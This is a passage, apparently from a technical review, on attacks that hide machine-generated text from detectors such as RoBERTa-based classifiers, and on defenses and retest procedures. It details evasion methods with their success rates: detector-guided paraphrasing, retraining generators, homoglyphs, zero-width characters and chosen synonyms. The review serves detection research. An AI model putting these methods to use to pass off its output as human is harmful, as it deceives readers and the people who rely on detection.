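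A later test contradicts these results. In *EASE*, Zhou, Wong and colleagues (2026) applied plain, repeated and adversarial paraphrasing to Wikipedia-style passages by Qwen3-8B, a newer model. Recall for OpenAI's large detector rose from 53.5% before rewriting to between 58.3% and 61.5% after it, so every version made detection slightly easier. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing guided by any of four detectors had reduced the same detector's recall to 1.3% or less. The source texts differ, and Zhou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but neither fact obviously explains such a large reversal. It is therefore uncertain whether Adversarial Paraphrasing works against RoBERTa on text from current models.

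### Changing how the generator writes

An attacker who controls the text generator can change its style before it writes anything. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on about 6,000 to 7,000 pairs of texts for each subject, each pair containing a human text and one by the model itself. The training method, direct preference optimization, made the human text more probable and the model's own text less probable. It used no scores from the detectors under test.

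The detector was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on text from the original models and tested on text from the retrained ones. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the human and machine classes.

| Generator and subject | Original | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BBC news | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Llama, research abstracts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, BBC news | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
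| Gemma, research abstracts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The original score of 1.00 means the detector flagged almost no human-written articles. Those articles didn't change, so an F1 of 0.52 implies it caught only about 20% of the retrained Llama's news. But the same procedure barely affected the detector in the other three cases.

Retraining did not make Llama's writing more human overall. Pedrotti and colleagues scored how well a large set of linguistic features separated its news from real articles, with 0 meaning no separation, and got 0.763 before training and 0.764 after. A second version, trained on pairs chosen for their large differences in particular features, came closer to human style at 0.714 but fooled RoBERTa less, with an F1 of 0.75. RoBERTa apparently failed because the text no longer resembled the Llama output it had trained on. RADAR showed the opposite pattern, with recall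 falling from 93.2% to 62.0% on the first version and 32.4% on the second, so closeness to human style may affect some detectors more than others.

When people tried to pick the machine-written article from a pair, their accuracy was mostly between 40% and 60%, close to chance, both before and after the training. Pedrotti and colleagues take this as a sign that the text remained coherent, but they didn't ask anyone to judge its fluency.

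Changing the sampling settings requires neither edits nor training. Switching GROVER to full-vocabulary sampling, for instance, lowered RoBERTa-Defense's recall by 22.0% and the text's GRUEN quality score by only 3.6%. The *EASE* method instead varies the randomness from word to word, adding the most where the model is most certain of its next word. It cut the recall of OpenAI's large detector on Qwen3-8B's text from 53.5% to 25.0% without consulting any detector. Perplexity rose from 4.2 to 7.8, and the paper has no reader study to show whether people would notice the difference.

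### Fluency or selection?

Cheng and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the effect of fluency from that of selection by the detector's score, because the same model wrote both the plain and the adversarial paraphrases from the same instructions. The plain paraphrases had better quality ratings and lower perplexity (9.3, against 14.3 for those guided by OpenAI's large detector), but that detector separated them from human text as well as it had the originals, so fluency alone helped the attacker little. Selection by the detector's score made the text slightly worse, but the detector then tended to rate human text as more likely to be machine-generated than the paraphrases.

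Selection also pushes the paraphraser toward less likely words, which alone might have fooled the detector. The perplexity figures are evidence against this explanation. The unedited machine texts had an average perplexity of 14.9, about the same as the adversarial paraphrases, yet the detector's AUROC was 0.789 on the unedited texts and 0.147 on the paraphrases. A more direct control would have the paraphraser choose at random from the same 50 candidates, adjusted to reach the same perplexity. If those texts remained detectable, the effect would have to come from using the detector's scores to choose words.

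Attacks can succeed without selection, however. Paraphrasing GROVER's news with DIPPER, retraining Llama and changing the sampling settings all did. Each made the text less like the machine writing the detector had trained on, but the attacker couldn't know in advance whether the change would be enough. Retraining Llama hid most of its news but left nearly all of its research abstracts detectable. An attacker can use a detector's scores to find which changes help evade it, while fluency mainly helps the text get past human readers.

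## Scoring the test without misleading numbers

Researchers can summarize a detector's scores from before and after an attack in several ways. DFTFooler, the query-free attack by Pu and colleagues, had an evasion rate of 51.4% against RoBERTa-Defense. The same result can look far milder if a paper reports accuracy instead.

### From evasion rate to recall

The detector's recall started at 91.7%, so it falls to 0.917 × (1 − 0.514), or about 44.6%. The other figures below also use the detector's false-positive rate of about 20.7%.

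| Score | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 91.7% | 44.6% | −47.1 |
| Precision, half the texts machine-generated | 81.6% | 68.3% | −13.3 |
| Accuracy, half the texts machine-generated | 85.5% | 61.9% | −23.6 |
| Accuracy, one text in ten machine-generated | 80.6% | 75.8% | −4.7 |

The attack looks mild in the last row because 90% of the texts are human-written and the attack doesn't change them. A detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate on that mix.

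The conversion assumes that texts the detector missed before the attack stay missed. DFTFooler does not query the detector, so in practice it would edit those texts too, and some of the edits might raise their scores above the threshold. The missed texts make up 8.3% of the machine texts, so recall after the attack could be as high as 52.9% if the detector then caught all of them, which is unlikely.

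Some papers count success over all machine texts, including those the detector would have missed without an attack. Counted this way, DFTFooler's success rate would be 55.4%. The difference is small when the detector has high recall but large when it has low recall. Creanga and Dinu report that homoglyph swaps succeeded 97% of the time at a threshold of 0.9999, where their detector caught only 1.2% of unedited machine texts and missed the other 98.8%. If the 97% covers all machine texts, the swaps didn't increase the share that passed, but if it covers only texts the detector had flagged, it is probably based on very few.

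### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, but an AUROC of 0.02 means that machine text scores lower than human text in 98% of pairs. Treating low scores as the sign of a machine would therefore give an AUROC of 0.98.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Stumbling Blocks*, describe how an attack can take a detector from failing to separate human and machine text to ranking them in reverse. Some of the detectors they tested average the probabilities that a language model gives to a text's words, and this average is normally higher for machine text. Adding typos to machine text lowers its average. After a few typos, the human and machine scores overlap and AUROC is near 0.5. After more, most machine texts score below the human ones, and AUROC approaches 0.

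If the threshold doesn't change, recall is close to zero at the end of this process. But the detector's owner could add a second threshold at the bottom of the human range and flag texts that score below it. Setting the two thresholds at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of human scores would keep the total false-positive rate at 1%.

An attacker who can see the scores could get around this by stopping the edits once the text scores in the middle of the human range. The low threshold also detects edits rather than authorship, so a person's own text with the same typos or invisible characters might score below it too.

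An AUROC below 0.5 on *unedited* text may come from a mistake in the test. Creanga and Dinu report an AUROC of 0.217 for Binoculars, a detector that divides a text's perplexity by a related measure from a second language model. This score is low for machine text, so researchers have to reverse its sign before computing AUROC. Shill and Nandi evidently did, since their threshold for Binoculars is −0.869. If Creanga and Dinu didn't, the correct figure is 0.783.

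### Editing human text as well

Robustness tests usually edit the machine texts and compare them with untouched human ones. In October 2026, Shill and Nandi called this a one-sided test and proposed a two-sided one, in which human texts receive the same edits. With H and M for a random human and machine text, and Hₐ and Mₐ for the same texts after attack *a*, the two scores are:

one-sided AUROC = P( D(Mₐ) > D(H) )
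two-sided AUROC = P( D(Mₐ) > D(Hₐ) )

They also report the share of edited human texts that score above the threshold τ, which they set to flag 1% of unedited human texts. They never recalibrate τ on edited texts, so any rise above 1% comes from the edits.

The main data are 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from RAID, spread evenly over its eight domains, each with RAID's eleven attacks. A repeat of the test uses the same number of texts from DetectRL, a benchmark with four domains, four text generators and its own attacks. Seven of the nine detectors use word probabilities: Binoculars, three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, log probability, log rank, and Lastde, which treats a text's probabilities as a time series. The other two are trained classifiers, RADAR and the HC3 detector, the latter listed simply as RoBERTa.

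In the one-sided test, AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack, and 31 of those gains were statistically significant. In the two-sided test, no combination had a significant gain, and 93 had a significant loss.

Zero-width characters raised the log-probability detector's one-sided AUROC on RAID from 0.752 to 0.996, which makes the attack appear to help the detector. But the characters raised the scores of human texts even more, probably because an invisible character that recurs at every other position is easy to predict. The two-sided AUROC was 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the edited human texts.

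That 98% isn't an estimate of how many honest writers the detector would accuse. Shill and Nandi point out that formatting and invisible characters routinely alter human text, but ordinary copying and pasting doesn't put a zero-width space between every two letters. The labels are also debatable for some attacks. When DIPPER paraphrases a human text, a language model writes the new wording, so flagging the result isn't obviously an error.

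### The RoBERTa results

The table gives the HC3 detector's results on RAID. Recall and false positives use the same threshold throughout.

| Edit | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC | Recall | Edited human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | – | 23% | 1% |
| DIPPER paraphrase | 0.81 | 0.65 | 19% | 7% |
| Synonyms | 0.70 | 0.71 | 17% | 1% |
| Homoglyphs | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |
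| Zero-width spaces | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |
| Extra ordinary spaces | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0% | 0% |
| Paragraph breaks | 0.39 | 0.68 | 1% | 0% |
| Swapped capitals | 0.67 | 0.74 | 11% | 0% |
| Deleted articles | 0.69 | 0.73 | 16% | 0% |
| British spelling | 0.72 | 0.73 | 21% | 1% |
| Misspellings | 0.71 | 0.73 | 21% | 1% |
| Changed digits | 0.72 | 0.73 | 22% | 1% |

Zero-width spaces lowered the one-sided AUROC from 0.724 to 0.019, the largest drop for any detector and attack on RAID. A second threshold could separate the attacked texts from ordinary human writing, but not from human texts with the same invisible characters. For that comparison, the two-sided AUROC was 0.47, about the same as guessing.

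Extra spaces did almost the same damage by the one-sided measure, but the two-sided AUROC was 0.64. The spaces lowered all the scores but kept much of their order, so the scores still gave some information about who wrote the text. The detector's threshold was far too high for such text. Its owner could set a separate threshold for text with extra spaces if they could recognize it, but removing the spaces would be simpler.

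Paraphrasing moved the two main scores in opposite directions. AUROC *rose* from 0.724 to 0.814 while recall fell from 23% to 19%. This is possible because AUROC counts every pair of texts, whereas recall depends only on which texts are above the threshold. A flagged text outscores about 99.5% of human texts, so the average position *u* of the unflagged machine texts follows from the published figures:

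before: 0.724 = 0.23 × 0.995 + 0.77 × u, so u = 0.64
after: 0.814 = 0.19 × 0.995 + 0.81 × u, so u = 0.77

The average unflagged machine text outscored 64% of human texts before paraphrasing and 77% after it. This increase raises AUROC but makes no difference to an owner who flags only texts above the 99th percentile. Recall fell by about 30 of 720 texts, which could partly be chance. For Binoculars, AUROC also rose, by 0.081, and recall fell from 74% to 68%. Both of those changes were statistically significant.

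### How much the detector had to lose

Synonyms lowered the HC3 detector's AUROC by only 0.028, and Shill and Nandi conclude that they barely affect trained classifiers. But the detector's recall fell from 23% to 17%, so it lost about a quarter of the texts it had been catching. That share is close to the 26.5% evasion rate for random synonyms against RoBERTa-Defense, which started with a recall of 91.7%. The HC3 detector's loss is only six percentage points because its recall was already low.

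The low starting recall comes partly from the choice of texts. The HC3 detector's AUROC was 0.943 on its best combination of text generator and sampling method but only 0.321 on its worst, text sampled from the model MPT. Averaging attack results over such a mix combines texts that the detector recognizes with texts that it tends to score as less machine-like than human writing even before any edits.

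Using a single threshold for all eight domains also lowers recall. For each domain, Dugan and colleagues found the threshold that would flag 5% of human texts. For the HC3 detector, these thresholds ranged from 0.007 for research abstracts to 0.998 for recipes. A threshold strict enough for recipes therefore misses many machine-written abstracts that a lower one would catch. Even with the per-domain thresholds, the detector caught 72.3% of machine-written abstracts and only 5.9% of machine-written recipes. With the common threshold of 0.5, it flagged 15.8% of all human texts.

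DetectRL's word-substitution attack lowered the detector's AUROC on that benchmark from 0.84 on unedited text to 0.69 and cut its recall from 17% to 2%. Whether trained classifiers withstand changes in wording therefore depends on which words the attack changes.

### Why RAID's synonyms can't stand in for chosen ones

RAID selects synonyms by their probability under BERT, which isn't strictly random but doesn't target a detector either. Dugan and colleagues mask each token in turn and take BERT's 20 most likely replacements. They discard any with a different part of speech or a cosine similarity below 0.5 to the original word, pool the rest and make the most probable swaps. In Shill and Nandi's sample, this changed a median of 21% of the words.

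DFTFooler picks the least probable synonym. Dugan and colleagues had planned to use it, but found its replacements poor and easy to spot, so they used synonyms that BERT considers likely. These probably read better, but they may also look typical of machine text. With these synonyms, recall for OpenAI's large detector rose from 56.7% to 79.4%, while recall for Binoculars fell from 79.6% to 43.5%. Dugan and colleagues suspect that BERT's choices made the texts more like the GPT-2 output that OpenAI's detector was trained on, because these models come from the same period and learned from similar data.

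Guided searches had a very different outcome on the HC3 detector. Huang and colleagues reduced its recall from 98% to 0% with PWWS, and HMGC reduced it from nearly 100% to 2.7%. Both attacks used text much closer to the detector's training data, where its recall started far higher, and PWWS also had loose constraints on meaning, but the attacks were on the same published model. RAID's synonym test measures how well a detector tolerates ordinary changes of wording. A good result on it doesn't rule out total failure when an attacker chooses words using the detector's scores.

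### A perfect AUROC without a workable threshold

Creanga and Dinu's RoBERTa detector had an AUROC of 1.000 in all five domains of M4, so each domain should have a threshold that catches every machine text and flags no human ones. But neither threshold they report comes close to separating human and machine texts that well.

| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
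| 0.5 | 76.3% | 98.5% |
| 0.9999 | 0% | 1.2% |

These figures can't come from the same texts as the perfect AUROC. At the default threshold, 1.5% of the machine texts scored below 0.5 while 76.3% of the human texts scored above it. Pairing any of those machine texts with any of those human texts gives a wrong order, which sets a limit on the AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1 − 0.015 × 0.763 ≈ 0.989

The true value could be much lower, since texts on the same side of the threshold may also be in the wrong order. Pooling five domains could produce misordered pairs even if the texts within each domain were perfectly ordered. But pooling wouldn't explain the 76.3% if that figure is for arXiv abstracts alone, as Creanga and Dinu say in one place. Elsewhere, they give the same percentage for all human text from M4.

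The most likely explanation is that they used different test sets. They mention a smaller set of template-generated texts for "baseline tests", which would be easy to separate from human writing, but they don't say whether the AUROC figures used it. Readers therefore can't combine the perfect AUROC with the paper's attack results and conclude that homoglyphs made a nearly flawless detector miss 41% of the machine-generated texts it had previously caught.

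They also report only two thresholds. The human texts' average score was 0.762, almost the same as the share flagged, so the flagged ones must have scored very close to 1, like the machine texts. Any useful threshold would then also be very close to 1, where scores differ only in the last few decimal places. Ranking the texts by log-odds and setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the human texts would show how much recall is possible at a 1% false-positive rate.

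### What a 35% average drop covers

*Stumbling Blocks* was an early attempt to compare many detectors and attacks on one scale. Wang and colleagues ran 12 attacks on eight detectors, mostly using news-style text from GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Some attacks edited or paraphrased finished text, and others changed the prompt or intervened while the model was generating text, but none used the detector's scores.

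The paper tests most attacks at varying strengths, measured by a "budget" suited to each kind. The budget for character edits is edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced. Paraphrases are measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Attacks made while the model is generating text are measured by perplexity and by MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of machine texts resembles a set of human ones. These scales have no common unit, so the paper can't show whether ten typos change a text more or less than one paraphrased sentence does.

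The paper's headline result is an average performance drop of 35% across all detectors and attacks. This percentage is hard to interpret because it is relative to each detector's AUROC on unedited text. A detector that falls from 0.90 to 0.50 loses 44%, and one that falls from 0.60 to 0.50 loses 17%, although both end up at chance. The average also doesn't match the paper's leaderboard, where the overall scores imply a drop of about 26% and the scores for character edits alone imply 35%.

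RoBERTa detectors vary widely around the average. Under character edits, the smaller version of OpenAI's detector kept 37% of its AUROC, falling from 0.83 to about 0.30, while the HC3 detector's AUROC rose to 108% of its original value, or about 0.95. The HC3 detector collapsed on RAID, where the edits were much heavier. Wang and colleagues changed at most one character per word, and many of the look-alikes in their printed example are accented letters. RAID replaces every letter that has a look-alike and puts invisible spaces between all the letters. The heavier edits may not fully explain the collapse, since extra ordinary spaces, a fairly light edit, also defeated the HC3 detector on RAID.

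Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a DeBERTa detector whose AUROC of 0.919 on unedited text was the highest of any trained classifier they tested. It caught 5.4% of the machine texts at a 5% false-positive rate and 99.6% at a 20% rate. The top-scoring 5% of human texts ranked above almost 95% of the machine texts, so the detector was nearly useless to anyone who couldn't accept many false accusations.

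### A checklist for reading a published result

1. Find the recall before the attack, and work out the relative loss as well as the loss in points.
2. Find the false-positive rate at the same threshold and on the same texts.
3. Check what "success" is a share of. If it includes texts that the detector had already missed, subtract the share that passed unedited to see what the attack added.
4. Check whether the researchers kept the threshold fixed. If they chose a new one after the attack, they measured a detector whose owner already knew about the edits.
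5. If AUROC is below 0.5 after an attack, treat the scores as reversed, not random. If it is below 0.5 before the attack, suspect a sign error or unsuitable test texts.
6. Look for results on edited human text, particularly when an attack seems to *improve* detection. A gain may mean that the detector is recognizing the edit.
7. See how the attack chose its edits and how many it made. "Synonym substitution" can mean BERT's favorite words or the result of a thousand queries to the detector.
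8. Look for separate results by text generator, domain and length. RADAR, for example, flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%.
9. Check the number of texts behind the threshold as well as the number attacked. With 720 human texts, a 1% threshold depends on the seven or so that score highest.

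## Repairing the detector and attacking it again

A developer whose detector fails a robustness test can clean its input, add a check for tampering, retrain it or redesign it. These repairs range from a few lines of code to a new model. Each stops some known attacks, but an attacker may run the search again on the repaired detector or choose edits that the repair doesn't cover.

### Cleaning the text first

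Sanitization defends against character edits. Shill and Nandi delete zero-width characters and use a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alike characters with the Latin letters they resemble. They then apply NFKC, a standard Unicode normalization that turns variants of a character, such as full-width letters, into the ordinary form. A second version also reduces every run of spaces to a single space.

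NFKC alone does not remove homoglyphs, because Unicode defines the Cyrillic "а" as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. When Creanga and Dinu applied NFKC to texts with 20% of their characters swapped, the evasion rate stayed at 41%, while using a table of look-alike characters cut it to 2%.

Zero-width edits are easier to undo. Cleaning restored 97% of Shill and Nandi's documents exactly, and all nine detectors recovered their recall. The table shows the HC3 detector's recall after cleaning, as a share of its recall on unedited text.

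| Edit | 47-pair table | 47-pair table, spaces collapsed | Unicode's full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width spaces | 100% | 100% | 102% |
| Homoglyphs | 94% | 94% | 81% |
| Extra ordinary spaces | 0% | 90% | 92% |

Cleaning can at best restore a detector's original detection rate. The HC3 detector caught 23% of the unedited machine texts, so restoring 94% of that rate means catching about 22%.

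Unicode's full table, with 1,861 entries, handled homoglyphs worse than the small table. On RAID, both tables reversed more than 99% of the swaps, but the full table also altered 15% of the unedited documents, compared with 3% for the small one. The full table maps many characters to the same letter, so it converts a look-alike of capital "I" to a lowercase "l".

The small table has an advantage here because Shill and Nandi built it around the characters that RAID's attack uses. On DetectRL, which uses other look-alikes, it reversed only 61.8% of the swaps, compared with 98.0% for the full table. Even on RAID it misses one Cyrillic version of capital "I", so it restored only 31% of the homoglyph texts exactly. An attacker who knows the table could use look-alikes outside it, but neither paper tests this. A check for words that mix alphabets would be harder to get around, since it doesn't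 need a complete list.

In Shill and Nandi's results, collapsing spaces raised the HC3 detector's false-positive rate on unedited human text by an unreported amount, although they say the step has no downside. Applying the full table raised false positives for four of the nine detectors. That run apparently collapsed spaces too, since it undid the extra-space edit, so the table may not have caused all four increases.

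Cleaning can't reverse word substitutions. A table can map the Cyrillic "а" back to "a", but it can't identify where "tested" has replaced "approved". Shill and Nandi compared the three-character sequences in edited and original texts and found a similarity of 0.69 both before and after cleaning.

They also tried paraphrasing each text five times and scoring the paraphrases, reasoning that an attacker can't control what a paraphraser writes. This made detection worse, lowering Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on unedited text and from 0.96 to 0.77 on text that an attacker had already paraphrased. The paraphraser had removed much of the evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote the original.

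### Looking for the substituted words

A developer can also look for signs of word substitution without retraining the detector. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for text classifiers in general. The method uses an ELECTRA-type language model, which is trained on sentences where a second model has replaced some of the words. It learns to estimate the probability that each token is a replacement.

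RTD-Guard hides the few most suspicious tokens and runs the classifier on the text before and after. If c is the classifier's confidence in its first verdict and c′ its confidence in the same verdict afterward, the guard computes

S = (c − c′)²

and reports an attack if S is above a set limit. Suppose an attack has lowered a machine text's score to 0.45, so the detector calls it human with a confidence of 0.55. Hiding two replaced words raises the score to 0.90, which leaves a confidence of 0.10 in "human", and S is about 0.20. If hiding two words in an untouched text moves the confidence only from 0.95 to 0.93, S is 0.0004.

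The method relies on attacked texts lying close to the threshold, where the loss of one or two replacements can reverse the verdict again.

Stricter fluency constraints would probably hide some of the replaced words. DFTFooler's improbable synonyms should be easy to find, while RAFT's replacements fit their context better. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues report that an older defense, which swaps rare words for common synonyms, performs worse when an attack doesn't use rare words. But ELECTRA may still detect replacements that fit their context, because it was trained on plausible replacements from a language model. HMGC takes its candidates from a similar kind of model.

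An adaptive attacker could run ELECTRA too and reject any replacement it flags. That would leave fewer words to choose from, and tight constraints can greatly reduce an attack's success rate, as Morris and colleagues found with TextFooler. The guard could therefore be useful even if it never caught this attacker, because avoiding it might make most attacks fail. Zhu and colleagues' threat model doesn't cover this case, because in it the attacker can query the classifier but not the guard.

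With a detector of machine text, the guard may also flag unaltered human writing as an attack. People use unexpected words, which ELECTRA may wrongly label as replacements. If the detector counts those words as evidence of a human author, hiding them could change its confidence enough to trigger the guard. The guard also has little to detect in a fully paraphrased passage, which contains no isolated replacements.

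### Training on damaged text

The easiest change to training is to damage some of the examples at random. Liang and colleagues selected each training caption with a probability of one half and deleted a random number of its words, up to a third. They retrained the final layer of OpenAI's detector on the resulting captions and compared it with a detector retrained the same way on intact captions.

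| Edit to the test captions | AUROC, intact training | AUROC, random removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.863 | 0.852 |
| Articles deleted | 0.477 | 0.650 |
| Adjectives deleted | 0.483 | 0.649 |
| Adverbs deleted | 0.462 | 0.666 |
| Letters swapped in articles | 0.324 | 0.362 |
| Letters swapped in adverbs | 0.196 | 0.296 |

Training with random removal helped the detector most against deletions, the kind of damage it had trained on, and much less against Greek letters, which were absent from its training. Its average score over all six attacks, including one that swaps letters in adjectives, was 0.497, no better than chance. The paper reports a 9.4% improvement over training on intact text, but the figures in its table imply about 32%. The attacks followed fixed rules, so the experiment didn't test the detector against an attacker who adapts.

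A related method, RanMASK, hides 30% of each text during training and detection. Huang and colleagues found that it raised a RoBERTa detector's recall under the PWWS word-replacement attack from 38.5% to 50% on HC3. But it also flagged 6.4% of unedited human answers, compared with 0.3% for plain RoBERTa.

Retraining the detector on the attack's output takes more work but can achieve more. Zhou and colleagues did this for ten rounds with the HMGC attack, starting from the surrogate they had trained to imitate CheckGPT. In each round they attacked the current detector on 9,000 new texts, added 80% of the attacked texts to its training data and used the other 1,800 for evaluation. Attack success is the relative fall in the detector's recall.

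| Round | Attack success | Recall under attack | Human texts flagged (derived) | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.56% | 0.4% | 2% | 9 |
| 4 | 67.35% | 32.6% | 7% | 26 |
| 6 | 21.29% | 78.3% | 12% | 32 |
| 8 | 9.47% | 90.2% | 10% | 33 |
| 10 | 14.85% | 85.1% | 11% | 32 |

The first two rounds of retraining barely helped, and the attack still succeeded 95.21% of the time in round three. By round seven, the detector had been trained on about 50,000 attack results. The attack's success rate rose after round eight by more than chance would normally produce with about 900 machine-generated texts per evaluation, so more rounds don't guarantee more robustness. Zhou and colleagues consider even the final detector impractical because it misses more than 10% of attacked texts.

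It also flags more human writing. Their table doesn't list false-positive rates, but its "AUC" figures appear to be simple averages of the accuracy on human text and the accuracy on machine text. If so, the false-positive rate in round eight is

1 − (2 × 0.900 − 0.902) = 0.102

The same calculation on the paper's HC3 results gives 99.4% accuracy on human text under every attack, as expected, because none of those attacks edits human text. Part of the retrained detector's apparent robustness therefore comes from a greater tendency to call any text machine-generated.

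In each round of this experiment, HMGC adapts only by searching for new words that fool the retrained detector, using the same method. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the retrained detector on a different attack, such as paraphrasing.

### Training the attacker and detector together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, also train a detector on attacks, but their system, GREATER, trains the attacker at the same time. At each training step, the attacker updates its estimates of which words matter and produces new attacked texts. The detector then trains on both the original and the attacked texts, so the attacks it learns from get harder as the attacker improves.

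The attacker works in four stages:

1. A small network ranks the words using information from a surrogate model.
2. The attacker shifts the surrogate's numerical representations of the top-ranked words in the direction that changes its output most. It converts the result back into possible replacement words with the right part of speech.
3. It replaces one word at a time, querying the detector after each change, until the detector's verdict changes.
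4. It restores each original word in turn and keeps the restoration if the text still evades detection.

Li and colleagues tested the defense on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. They compared the defended detector with detectors trained on a fixed set of either edited texts or paraphrases. The figures are evasion rates.

| Attack | No defense | Trained on edits | Trained on paraphrases | GREATER |
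|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed edits | 34.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 8.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| HMGC | 30.0% | 6.5% | 27.3% | 2.3% |
| PWWS | 61.5% | 48.5% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
| GREATER's own attack | 96.6% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 46.1% |

Training on a fixed set worked well against the attack it contained but often did little against others. The detector trained on edits resisted mixed edits better than GREATER did, but TextFooler still evaded it about 71% of the time. GREATER resisted many attacks it hadn't trained on, which is the best evidence here that a training repair can generalize.

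In the hardest test, shown in the last row, GREATER's own attack still evaded the defended detector 46.1% of the time. It used 191 queries per text, up from 63, but that is still fewer than TextFooler used on the undefended detector. The paper's headline figure, an average evasion rate of 5.53% over all the attacks, obscures this result.

The main comparison with other defenses is also misleading, though this one understates GREATER's lead. Li and colleagues report an improvement of 0.67 percentage points over the best earlier method, OUTFOX. They couldn't run the query-based attacks on OUTFOX, so its 6.20% average covers only the simpler attacks. On those, GREATER averaged 1.78%, which is 4.4 points lower.

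GREATER also reduced the evasion rate of paraphrasing against ordinary RoBERTa, from 81.9% to 15.3% for the base version and from 30.2% to 5.4% for the large version. The main results don't list false-positive rates, so it's unclear whether the defended detectors also flagged more human text, as Zhou and colleagues' apparently did.

### Changing the detector's design

Huang and colleagues added a denoising network between RoBERTa and its final layer. The network compresses RoBERTa's list of numbers for each token, adds random noise, and is trained to reconstruct the original list. The final layer then classifies the text from the reconstruction. Because the noise alters every token's representation during training, the detector should depend less on the exact form of any one word.

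This wasn't enough by itself. Without one further change, the redesigned detector was *less* robust on HC3 than plain RoBERTa. The missing piece was a penalty for inconsistency. In training, Huang and colleagues run each text through the network twice with different noise and compare the two scores, p and q. For two classes, their penalty works out to

½ × (p − q) × [ ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) ]

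With both parts in place, recall under PWWS on HC3 was 94.5%, compared with 38.5% for plain RoBERTa. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos, it was 87.5%, compared with 53.0%. The redesigned detector also did better on unfamiliar kinds of writing. On the Ghostbuster essays, news and stories, its recall under PWWS was 71%, compared with zero for plain RoBERTa. A rival defense that trained on attacked texts did well on HC3 but failed on both outside collections.

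The attacks queried the redesigned detector itself, so they could adapt their edits to its scores. However, the penalty may encourage extreme confidence, which can make a search fail without making the detector more robust. Training can reduce the penalty by pushing all the detector's scores toward 0 or 1. For example, two scores whose log-odds differ by 2 incur a penalty of about 0.38 if the log-odds are 0 and 2, but only about 0.0001 if they are 9 and 11. Rescaling the outputs before the attack, as Raina and colleagues recommend, would show how much of the improvement comes from greater robustness.

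FAST, one of the six detectors Pu and colleagues tested, relies on different evidence, a graph of the article's named entities. The graph links entities mentioned in the same sentence and repeated mentions of the same entity across sentences. FAST uses it to judge whether the facts fit together from one sentence to the next, because a generated article may be fluent but inconsistent about who did what.

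DFTFooler and random synonyms each evaded FAST, which uses an entity graph, only about half as often as they evaded RoBERTa-Defense. Replacing "announced" with "proclaimed" leaves the names in place, so much of the graph should stay the same, and Pu and colleagues consider this kind of evidence a promising direction. But BERT-Defense, which has no entity graph, was even harder to evade with DFTFooler, so the graph may not explain FAST's advantage. The graph also gave FAST almost no protection against TextFooler, which uses the detector's scores.

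### Known attacks in the RAID shared task

Developers can do very well if they know the attacks in advance. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition its authors ran on the RAID benchmark, in which nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The teams had RAID's training texts and the code for all 11 attacks, and the test contained no unfamiliar text generators or kinds of writing. The organizers measured recall at a 5% false-positive rate, with a separate threshold for each kind of writing.

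Two teams, Leidos and Pangram, tied for first place with 97.7%. The averages in the last column include the organizers' baseline detectors.

| Edit | Leidos | Pangram | Average of all detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.3% | 69.5% |
| Homoglyphs | 97.3% | 91.9% | 49.2% |
| Paraphrase | 92.3% | 91.6% | 60.6% |
| Synonyms | 98.6% | 96.2% | 61.3% |
| Zero-width spaces | 92.7% | 99.3% | 67.9% |

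Leidos used a distilled RoBERTa, smaller than the base version, so a detector doesn't need to be large to resist attacks it has trained on. Pangram used a larger language model and normalized all incoming text, which probably explains its better result on zero-width spaces.

Homoglyphs, paraphrases and synonyms were the hardest edits for the entrants as a whole. Synonyms were not especially hard for the winners, but RAID doesn't choose its synonyms to fool a particular detector, so this result doesn't show how either winner would do against a guided search.

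A detector can also reach high recall in this test by recognizing the edits themselves, because the attacks changed only machine text. OpenAI's 2019 detector caught 55.7% of unedited machine texts but 99.9% of machine texts with zero-width spaces.

Other clues made the task easier. In RAID, machine-written recipes have numbered steps, unlike human ones, and human-written abstracts have regular line breaks that machine-written ones lack. When Dugan and colleagues removed the most obvious clues, the score of a RoBERTa detector trained on RAID fell from 92.67 to 89.67. Line breaks may also explain why collapsing spaces made the HC3 detector flag more human text. If that step also removed line breaks, some human texts lost a feature that had kept their scores low.

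### A retest procedure

A retest should check how the repaired detector classifies ordinary human writing, whether the original attack still works when the attacker can adapt, and whether a different attack works.

1. Set a new threshold, because a repair can shift all the scores. Use unedited human texts that played no part in training, and pass them through the same cleaning as everything else. Then keep the threshold fixed for the rest of the test.

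2. Measure the false-positive rate on a second set of unedited human texts. Include kinds of writing that the repair could affect, such as scientific abstracts with Greek letters or poems with unusual spacing. To distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 1% reliably, a tester needs about 2,300 texts for each version of the detector. Measure recall on unedited machine text as well, since a detector that flags less of everything isn't an improvement.

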